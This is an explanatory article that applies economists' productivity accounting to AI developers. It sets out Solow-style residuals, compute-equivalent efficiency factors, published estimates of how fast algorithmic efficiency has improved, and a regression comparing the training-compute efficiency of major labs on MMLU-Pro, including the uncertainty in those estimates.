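# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gaps between AI developers with productivity accounting

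## What is productivity accounting, and how is it applied to AI developers?

Productivity accounting is a family of methods economists use to split differences in output into a part explained by differences in inputs and a remainder, which they call productivity. They apply it to one country over time, to rich and poor countries in the same year, and to factories that make the same product. Researchers have recently applied it to AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train large AI models. In this case, output is capability, meaning how well a model performs on some test. The main input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The remainder is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute through better algorithms, data or engineering.

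If one developer matches another's model with a tenth of the training compute, its methods are in one sense ten times better. That figure measures compute saved, which can be very different from capability gained. It also includes the effects of anything besides methods that differed between the two developers.

### Growth and the residual

Robert Solow gave the accounting its standard form in 1957. It starts from a production function:

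Y = A·F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings) and L is labour. F describes how much those inputs yield with given methods, and A is a multiplier for everything else. If A rises by 10 percent, the same machines and the same workers produce 10 percent more. Nobody observes A directly. Economists measure the other quantities and work backwards:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

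The weight α is the output elasticity of capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. The two weights add up to one if doubling all inputs doubles output. In competitive markets, α equals capital's share of income, which statistical offices publish. If α is one third, output and capital both grow by 3 percent, and labour grows by 1 percent, the residual is about 1.3 percent. The level of A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to a weighted combination of all measured inputs.

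*Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) made this calculation for eighty years of American growth, a year before Solow's paper. Net output per head roughly quadrupled between the decade 1869–78 and the decade 1944–53, while hours worked per head fell slightly and capital per head tripled. With labour and capital weighted three to one, combined inputs per head rose by only 14 percent, so productivity must have risen by some 250 percent. Productivity still accounts for most of the growth under weights from the 1870s, which give increases of 44 percent for inputs and 175 percent for productivity.

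Abramovitz called this figure "some sort of measure of our ignorance" rather than a triumph of technology, because economists knew little about what makes productivity grow. The figure was probably also too high, since a count of hours misses a better-educated workforce and a count of capital leaves out spending on research, training and health. A larger economy may also get more from each unit of input because of its size. These effects all end up in the residual, and each has a close parallel in AI: better training data, spending on research, and methods that help only in large models.

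### Gaps between producers

The same arithmetic can compare two countries at one date as well as two years. The residual is then a gap in the level of productivity. Hall and Jones (1999), in *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output Per Worker*, made this comparison for 127 countries with data for 1988. An American worker produced about 35 times as much as a worker in Niger. Capital intensity contributed a factor of 1.5, schooling a factor of 3.1, and productivity the remaining factor of 7.7. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the gap have to be calculated in logarithms, which puts productivity's share at about 57 percent. Hall and Jones also note that countries, unlike years, have no natural order, so someone must choose one before using a method that compares neighbours in a sequence. The same issue arises in AI. In Hall and Jones's data, the choice made little difference.

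Firms within one industry are a closer parallel to AI developers. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes, on average, 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. For China and India, the survey cites ratios above five to one. Much of the gap also persists from year to year. A plant's productivity in one year predicts the next year's with a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of a lead fades in a year. If plants in mature industries differ by a factor of two, developers in a field as young and secretive as AI probably differ in productivity too.

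### Output, inputs and the scaling law

For an AI developer, Y is a measure of capability. It can be the score on one benchmark (a standard test), an index built from many benchmarks, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. For inputs, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the drivers of progress. It counts one model as more efficient than another if the first reaches the same performance with less compute.

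Syverson distinguishes total factor productivity from single-factor productivity, such as output per hour worked. Two factories with identical technology can differ widely in output per hour because one has more machines. Capability per unit of training compute is also a single-factor measure. A developer that spends heavily on expert-written data will look efficient in its use of compute, much as the factory with more machines looks efficient in its use of labour.

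The scaling law takes the place of F. It is a fitted formula that relates loss or capability to training compute, model size and data. In the version that Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, take from earlier work, loss has three parts:

loss = E + G/N^g + H/D^h

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. More parameters shrink the middle term and more text shrinks the last one, each with diminishing returns, while E remains no matter how large the training run is. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D operations. When a developer divides its compute sensibly between model size and data, compute alone predicts the loss fairly well, and over a limited range the relation is nearly a straight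 line on logarithmic axes. Benchmark scores, however, run from 0 to 100 percent and follow an S-shaped curve. Mertens and colleagues straighten it by replacing the score y with its log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)).

Solow could take the elasticity from national accounts, and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses a similar method for AI research as a whole. It treats the stock of computing power as capital and computing staff as labour, and uses the payroll share of American research organisations to set capital's elasticity at 0.20. At that value, ignoring staff growth, output doubles every ten years if computing power doubles every two, which is about the observed pace for papers and patents. Payroll statistics don't measure how more compute affects a single model's score, so for individual developers the elasticity has to come from the slope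 of a scaling law, which researchers estimate from controlled training runs or from a regression across released models.

### The compute factor

Let S be a capability measure and C training compute, and suppose that with existing methods

S = a + b·log10(C)

The slope b is the gain in capability from ten times more compute. Now a developer finds better methods, which raise the whole line by an amount d:

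S = a + d + b·log10(C)

Write d as b·(d/b) and bring it inside the logarithm:

S = a + b·log10(10^(d/b)·C)

The better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(d/b)

This is the compute factor, and Mertens and colleagues derive the same expression. Between two developers at the same date, M is the efficiency gap. The product M·C is effective compute, the amount the developer would have needed with the old methods. (Usage varies: *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also folds cheaper hardware into the term.)

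Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, shows the same thing on a graph. Capability rises with compute along a line, and better methods shift the line to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute saved, and the vertical distance is the capability gained. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for both less compute for a fixed capability and more capability for a fixed amount of compute. The single number M describes both only if the lines are parallel, an assumption Ho calls an oversimplification.

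The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) regress that score on the logarithm of training compute and get a slope of about 6.5, or 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Methods that add 15 points at unchanged compute therefore have a compute factor of 10. A single point is equivalent to about 17 percent more compute.

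In a hypothetical comparison over time, a developer's new model uses 100 times as much compute as its old one and scores 45 points higher. With the old methods, the same gain would have required 1,000 times as much compute, so M = 1,000/100 = 10. Effective compute has therefore grown 1,000-fold, a factor of 100 from compute multiplied by a factor of 10 from methods. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for a third of that growth.

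*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies productivity accounting to AI, using as its output measure the time people took to complete consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with AI assistance. Model progress over calendar time had a total effect of 0.083 on the logarithm of time taken. Growth in training compute explained 0.048 of that, and the paper treats the remaining 0.035 as the Solow residual of AI production. It attributes about 56 percent of the effect to compute and 44 percent to algorithms, though the printed coefficients give about 58 and 42. The residual also includes users' growing skill with the tools, which does not come from developers' algorithms.

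If two developers have equal scores on the same date and one used a tenth of the compute, the efficiency gap is 10. With equal compute, the more efficient developer would lead by 15 points. Usually both score and compute differ. For example, developer P might train with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and score 150, while developer Q trains with 10^25 FLOP and scores 147. Four times the compute should add 15 × log10(4), or about 9 points, but P leads by only 3. Q's better methods therefore account for the other 6 points, and M = 10^(6/15), or about 2.5.

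A regression does this for hundreds of models at once. Mertens and colleagues explain each model's log-odds on the MMLU-Pro benchmark by its compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder specific to the model. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. With compute and developer held constant, models from the last period, which ends in early 2025, have log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first. Shared progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. The same calculation converts each developer effect, the advantage common to all of one developer's models, into an efficiency gap.

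M is sensitive to the slope, b, because calculating M involves dividing by b, so halving b squares M. When Mertens and colleagues keep only the larger models of major developers, the slope falls from 0.79 to 0.47, and a shift of 0.69 would then correspond to a factor of 30 instead of 7.5. The slope estimate is open to dispute, because developers with better methods may also buy more compute.

The division by b also explains why compute factors look so large compared with the figures for factories. If doubling all inputs doubles output, a plant that produces twice as much from the same inputs also needs half the inputs to produce the same output, so both measures put its advantage at a factor of two. Returns to training compute diminish steeply, so the two measures differ. If output grew with compute to the power 0.1, for example, a twofold advantage in output would correspond to a compute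 factor of 2^10, or 1,024. An efficiency gap of 10 between AI developers is therefore not evidence that they differ more than Syverson's plants do.

### Where the analogy is weak

AI capability has no natural unit like the tonnes used to measure a steelworks' output, and any rescaling of a test that keeps models in the same order is as legitimate as the original. When Cunningham and colleagues need an elasticity, they measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch index, and a different choice would have given a different elasticity. The size of a lead in points, such as 6 points, also depends on the scale. The compute factor partly avoids this problem because it compares the compute behind equally capable models, and models that tie on one scale still tie after rescaling.

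Capability also lacks a price. Economists add cars and trucks together by weighting each by its price, but no market separately prices a model's ability to write code, translate or prove theorems, so an index of capability needs weights from another source. Prices are an imperfect solution even for factories, because a plant's revenue reflects its market power as well as its efficiency, as Syverson warns. Many benchmarks also have a ceiling, as Douglas and Verstyuk point out. Near a perfect score, even a large improvement in methods barely changes the measured output.

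A harder problem is that older methods may be unable to do some things with any amount of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology separately. Efficiency is the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all. A compute factor puts both on one scale. Using one assumes that the old methods would have reached the new level given enough compute. That is a modest extrapolation for a factor of 3, and somebody could check it, but nobody has the compute to check a factor of 1,000 at the frontier.

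Finally, one firm's output can become another's input. In ordinary accounts, a carmaker's steel is an intermediate good, which statisticians either count as an input or handle by subtracting its cost from output. In AI the usual case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold if only the student's own training is counted, but training the teacher and the first student together takes slightly more compute than training the teacher alone. As Ho notes, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without raising what the largest training run could achieve, so effective compute loses its usual meaning. If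 the teacher belongs to a rival, the student's developer may also have no invoice recording the input.

The same thing happens inside a single firm. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a developer's AI systems help with the research that improves its algorithms, so part of this year's residual comes from last year's output.

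## How fast has algorithmic efficiency improved across the field?

An annual compute factor compares the whole field with itself a year earlier. At 3× a year, a capability that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP last year takes 10^24 FLOP now. Some researchers instead give a halving time, the number of months T in which the compute needed halves. The annual factor is then 2^(12/T), so a halving time of eight months is about 2.8× a year.

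Researchers estimate the rate of improvement in two ways. They can pick a score and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it, or fit a scaling law with a time trend to a large set of models.

### The least compute for a fixed score

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much less training compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less in 2014, and EfficientNet needed 44 times less in 2019. The compute required fell by about 1.7× a year over those seven years, halving roughly every 15 months.

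Efficiency improved much faster in comparisons over shorter periods. In translation, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) beat a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute. A retrained version of OpenAI's Dota 2 player surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the compute. That rate would amount to a 625-fold efficiency gain in a year if sustained.

The method requires no assumption about the shape of the scaling law, but it relies on only a few models, so one unusually inefficient or efficient model can determine the slope. It also measures progress only from when a model first reaches the score. OpenAI notes that algorithmic breakthroughs may already have reduced the compute required from infeasible to merely high by then, and the estimate excludes that progress.

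### A scaling law with a time trend

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu returned to image recognition in 2022 with a statistical model. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year (1.4× to 8×), which is higher than the older estimate but doesn't rule it out. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu also attributed 25 to 70 percent of the improvement in performance to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to compute and 10 to 30 percent to data.

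Ho and colleagues carried the approach over to language models. They start from the scaling law of the previous section and let both of its reducible terms shrink with time:

loss = E + (G/N^g)·e^(−p·t) + (H/D^h)·e^(−q·t)

Here t is the number of years since a base date, while p and q are the rates at which the two terms fall when model size N and training text D stay the same. Shrinking the first term by e^(−p·t) has the same effect as multiplying N by e^((p/g)·t). Better methods therefore act like a model that grows at rate p/g and a training text that grows at rate q/h. Because training compute is proportional to N·D, the two rates add up:

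growth of effective compute from better methods = p/g + q/h

The fitted values are p = 0.004, g = 0.068, q = 0.036 and h = 0.040. The sum p/g + q/h is then 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year, which gives an annual factor of e^0.96, or 2.6. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), the source of the widely quoted figure of 3× a year.

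In these numbers, nearly all the progress comes from better use of data, but that split is unreliable because neither p nor q differs significantly from zero on its own. Higher estimates of one come with lower estimates of the other, and only their combined effect is stable.

Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together give a similar median halving time, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or roughly 256× to 1.6× a year. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of equation. As a check, they used the fixed-score method with three models as the standard, and found a halving time of 5.9 months for GPT-2's performance,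 6.9 for Gopher's and 14.9 for Megatron-LM's.

Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues are wary of the 22,000-fold figure because nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

Later work has kept the central estimate of 3× but weakened confidence in it. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× based on updated data. Ho also accepts that the equation wrongly treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, which could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold. The equation also treats progress as equally fast at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes based on experiments.

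### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text captures little of the effect of the later stages of training, and the best models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses the short life of benchmarks by giving every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty, and equals 50 percent when the two are the same. Two models that never took the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

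The paper converts capability gains into equivalent increases in compute using three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ in compute. On average, capability in these families rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, capability rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what compute explains. This is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

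Only twelve models determine that slope. The Llama 2 family alone would give 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and the intervals for the three families together run from 1× to 50×. The paper has no explanation for the flatter slope of Llama 3.1. Its other calculations, on largely the same data, show how much depends on method:

| Method | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1×–50× |
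| Slope from Llama families, most efficient models | 9× | 3×–40× |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1×–6.5× |
| Slope from all models, most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6×–4.8× |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20× | 7×–40× |
| Least compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 2×–400× |

The slope from all models is too steep because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains from methods are attributed to compute. This makes the estimated rate of efficiency improvement too low. That is a good reason in principle to prefer the Llama slopes, though twelve models from one company are weak evidence about the whole field.

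The narrow ranges in the middle of the table are also misleading, because they reflect the scatter of the data around one assumed relationship but leave out uncertainty about the relationship itself.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

The fixed-score method measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is instead the gain in capability that better methods give the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires knowing how capable a model trained with 2020 methods and today's compute would be. Nobody has trained such a model, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller training runs.

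The two rates would be equal if better methods saved the same proportion of compute at every level of capability and every developer worked alone. But a developer that is catching up can distil the leading model, copy published methods, and work knowing that the goal is attainable. These advantages reduce the compute needed to reach old capabilities without necessarily raising the frontier. A technique that helps only in the largest training runs raises the frontier without reducing the compute needed for old capabilities.

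A high estimate of catch-up progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores, spaced five points apart, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives nearly 60× a year.

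Individual lines fall by factors of about 2 to 30,000 a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. A field's methods don't improve that much in a week, so part of the slope reflects Grok 3's inefficiency. Without Grok 3, the line still falls by a factor of roughly 3,000 a year.

A reader of the post objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The reader argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so any later model that matched them would appear to show a large gain in efficiency. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader conceded the point.

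The estimates have other weaknesses. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and the calculation leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to work through a problem at length before answering. The data also lack weaker models from before 2023, so GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for several scores well below its own, which makes the starting compute on those lines too high.

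The median of 16× seems the better summary, since it hardly depends on the extreme lines. It is not far from the 10× that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds with the same method and a different index. Scher forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. The critic's forecast for one score came to about 13×, so Scher and the critic disagreed more about terminology than about the numbers.

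### Time saved at work

Benchmarks are a stand-in for usefulness, which *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* tries to measure directly. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 randomly assigned models or with no AI.

In the study, compute accounts for 56 percent of the yearly saving in time and the Solow residual for the other 44 percent. The residual lowers the logarithm of time taken by 0.035 a year, while tenfold more compute lowers it by 0.061. The residual is therefore equivalent to increasing compute by 0.035/0.061, or 0.58, orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.8.

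The figure is weak evidence, even though it is close to the others. The effect of compute is too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p ≈ 0.31), and the compute factor grows without limit as that effect approaches zero. The study also estimates the effect without holding release date constant, so the estimate probably includes some of the improvement in methods.

The choice of output matters even more here than with benchmarks. On analytical tasks, the models' unaided answers improved by about half a point on a seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in compute, but people working with the models scored about 4.3 whichever model they used. If output were defined as the quality of assisted work, there would be no measured progress to divide between compute and algorithms.

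### Estimates from 2026

Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI collects the published estimates, which range from about 1.1× to 300× a year when their error bars are included. Ho's best guess, which is a judgement rather than a calculation, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. It covers all stages of training, whereas the published estimates mostly miss improvements in post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) because developers rarely disclose how much compute those stages use.

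Ho also tests the guess against GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, which is hard to believe because both models are variants of the Transformer. Ho attributes much of the gain to better training data and to a few methods that save more compute as training runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues go further and call the usual model misspecified because it leaves out this dependence on scale. If they are right, part of the progress that seems to come from new inventions comes from using older ones in larger training runs, where they save more compute.

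A comparison within one company gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 2× to 5× a year.

The second half of 2026 has brought more new uses of these estimates than new measurements. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pooled four older figures into a rate of 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The four figures are the halving times for image recognition and for language models, a rate inferred from the falling price of running models, and an experimental estimate of about 1.1× that leaves out every gain that depends on scale. None of them draws on models from 2026, and the pool excludes the higher rates from benchmark indices,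 so the pooled rate is not evidence that progress has slowed since Ho's review.

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year. The lower end describes pretraining up to 2023 and the upper end describes catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025, so they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute. The compute needed for a given capability would take more than six years to fall a thousandfold at 3× a year, but only about 20 months at 60×.

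## How large are the measured gaps between developers?

Mertens and colleagues made the widest comparison of developers' efficiency so far, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. In their main estimates, ten well-known developers need between 2.3 and 61 times less training compute than small developers to reach the same score. Developers' methods very probably do differ that much in at least some cases. But the ranking of the companies changes depending on which models are included, and at least one of the compute figures behind the ranking looks wrong by a factor of 16.

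### What the regression compares

Each model's output is its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, rescaled so that zero means no better than guessing. In full, the regression described earlier is

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789·log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where C is training compute. The log-odds form follows Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, who compared 77 models from 21 families. Within each family, general capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

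Mertens and colleagues divide the sample into three periods, ending in September 2023, June 2024 and March 2025. They estimate separate developer effects for DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's model group), Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. They sort all other developers into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline, with its effect set to zero. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is therefore relative to that group, not to its closest rivals.

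The period effects give the 7.5-fold shared progress mentioned earlier. About 19 months separate the midpoints of the first and last periods, so progress averaged roughly 3.5× a year, close to older estimates for the field. However, all the measured progress came before mid-2024, since the effect is 0.702 for the second period and 0.692 for the third.

### Dividing up the variation

The regression accounts for 53 percent of the variation in log-odds between models (its R²). This figure is hard to divide among compute, period and developer because they overlap. OpenAI's models, for example, tend to be large, so some of their advantage could be credited to either compute or OpenAI. The overlap is credited to whichever factor enters the regression first.

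The Shapley decomposition, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Suppose that compute alone accounts for 40 percent of the variation, developer alone for 25 percent, and the two together for 50 percent. Compute adds 40 points if it enters first and 25 if it enters second, so its share is 32.5 points. Developer adds 25 points if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, so its share is 17.5 points. The shares add up to the 50 percent that the two account for together. With three factors, the average covers six orders.

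In the full sample, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation, developers for 14 percent and shared progress for about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models of the ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45 percent. When Mertens and colleagues split those models into a smaller and a larger half, the developers' share is as high as 34 percent.

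These shares describe a particular collection of models. If every developer used the same amount of compute, compute's share would be zero, even though more compute would still raise scores. Its share is high here partly because compute varies so much across the models, with those at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

### From a coefficient to an efficiency gap

Developer effects convert to compute factors in the same way as shared progress. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a factor of 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3, and Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a factor of about 60. The ratio between two developers depends on the difference between their effects. By this calculation, Microsoft is 10^((1.407 − 0.282)/0.789), or 27, times as efficient as DeepSeek.

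Converting the effects to compute factors makes the uncertainty much wider. OpenAI's effect is 0.805, which converts to a factor of about 10, with a standard error of 0.692 on the effect. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect runs from −0.55 to 2.16, which converts to compute factors from 0.2 to over 500 when the slope used in the division is held at 0.789. The data are therefore consistent with OpenAI being anywhere from five times less efficient than small developers to hundreds of times more efficient.

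The interval is so wide mainly because OpenAI's models are much larger than those of the baseline group. The comparison extends the compute slope over several orders of magnitude, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with the distance. The slope has a standard error of 0.192, which produces an error of 0.67 over three and a half orders of magnitude, about as large as the standard error of OpenAI's estimate. Anthropic and xAI have the same problem. At the usual 5 percent threshold, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek cannot be distinguished from small developers.

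Microsoft's estimate looks far more precise, with an interval of about 37× to 99×, but that interval is probably too narrow. Mertens and colleagues calculate standard errors by treating each developer's models as one cluster, which tends to understate the error in an effect specific to one cluster.

The criteria for choosing major developers also favour them. Seven of the ten qualified by having more than three models in the data and at least one score above 30 percent, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI qualified through well-known, high-performing models. A group selected partly for high scores will tend to look more efficient than the others. Mertens and colleagues report similar results when they add IBM, Mistral or Tencent to the list, so the exact membership is less likely to matter, but those are established companies too.

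### The ranking depends on the sample

The table converts the published coefficients into compute factors relative to Meta, because Meta appears in every sample. The last column uses only the 61 models with above-median compute from major developers.

| Developer | Relative to small developers, all models | Relative to Meta, all models | Relative to Meta, large models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 13× | 0.00005× |
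| Microsoft | 60.5× | 13× | 9.5× |
| 01.AI | 23× | 4.8× | 4.2× |
| xAI | 13× | 2.8× | 52× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 2.2× | 31× |
| Anthropic | 8.7× | 1.8× | 18× |
| Qwen | 7.0× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Google | 6.2× | 1.3× | 7.9× |
| Meta | 4.8× | 1× | 1× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 0.5× | 7.4× |

Microsoft is about 6 times as efficient as OpenAI across all models, but OpenAI is about 3 times as efficient as Microsoft when only the larger half of models is compared. The same restriction moves DeepSeek from half of Meta's efficiency to seven times it. Nvidia falls from first place to last, with Meta about 22,000 times as efficient. A gap that large cannot be a real difference in methods between two established companies. The more likely cause is that Nvidia has very few models in the larger half and at least one of them has an unusually low score for its compute.

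The ranking of Microsoft and OpenAI is uncertain in both samples. Their effects differ by 0.602 in the full sample and by 0.241 among large models, and each difference is smaller than OpenAI's standard error alone.

Some of the reversal may still be real. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which Ruan and colleagues list as a family trained on synthetic data, and a recipe that works well for small models may not work for large ones. The compute slope also differs between the smaller half of the major developers' models (1.096) and the larger half (0.467). Partly for that reason, shared progress is 1.7× among the small models and 51× among the large ones.

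Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.642 in the first period and higher by 0.128 and 0.160 in the next two, but neither increase was statistically significant. The test is weak because the standard errors are large (0.169 and 0.193), and it cannot show whether the slope depends on a model's size.

They also varied the shape of the equation, trying two asymmetric versions of the log-odds curve and replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend in months. The developer effects and variance shares stayed similar, which addresses the concern that a company looks efficient only because its models came out late in a long period. The reversal is instead caused by which models the sample includes.

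### Differences between one developer's models

Efficiency varies widely within companies as well as between them. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that among major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. That gap is larger than the 27-fold gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek.

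A factor of 41 is less dramatic when expressed in scores. It corresponds to 1.27 log-odds, roughly the difference between scoring 35 and 65 percent. Experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) could all contribute to the gap. Any error in a model's recorded compute would also contribute, because the regression cannot separate it from the gap.

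The spread is even wider on MATH Level 5, a specialised test made up of difficult mathematics problems, where the same calculation with scores from 785 models gives 186×. Which developer trained a model also seems to matter more on this test, and shared progress rises to 11×. Some developers probably trained specifically for mathematics, which raises their scores on this test without making them more efficient in general.

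Comparing one model from each of two companies therefore gives poor evidence about the companies, because either model might be unusually good or bad for its developer.

### The frontier and the smallest capable models

Mertens and colleagues also use the regression to explain changes between particular models. They first compare the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6 percent). They then compare two models that barely pass 15 percent, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's much smaller Minitron 4B.

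| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, which accounts for more than the whole improvement. The large negative figure for the individual model means that GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the research group behind the study, puts compute's share at 80 to 90 percent at the frontier. The breakdown of the improvement between the two models is easier to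 interpret than these shares of each model's performance, which depend on the chosen starting point.

These results all depend on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. If the true figure were ten times lower and the regression stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model's own contribution would rise from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, but GPT-4.5 would look less inefficient.

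Mertens and colleagues respond to this concern by rerunning the analysis without the 16 closed models whose compute is guesswork. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2 percent. Compute contributes 1.5 log-odds, or about four fifths of the 1.8 that the two scores imply. (The components printed for this rerun add up to 1.2 and the printed total is 2.5, so there is an error somewhere in the table.)

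Even that result depends on a doubtful estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The study puts it at 10^25.8 FLOP, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports an estimate 16 times lower, 4 × 10^24, for DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on V3. The estimates probably differ because Mertens and colleagues counted all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for any one token. With the lower figure, compute grew only about fivefold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3. At a slope of 0.789, that would explain 0.55 log-odds, less than a third of the improvement.

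The same correction would move DeepSeek up the ranking. If the compute for every DeepSeek model were overstated 16-fold, its factor would rise from 2.3 to about 36. Some of its models use all their parameters for every token and need no correction, so the true factor should lie between these two figures. DeepSeek probably ranks last in the full sample only because its compute is overstated.

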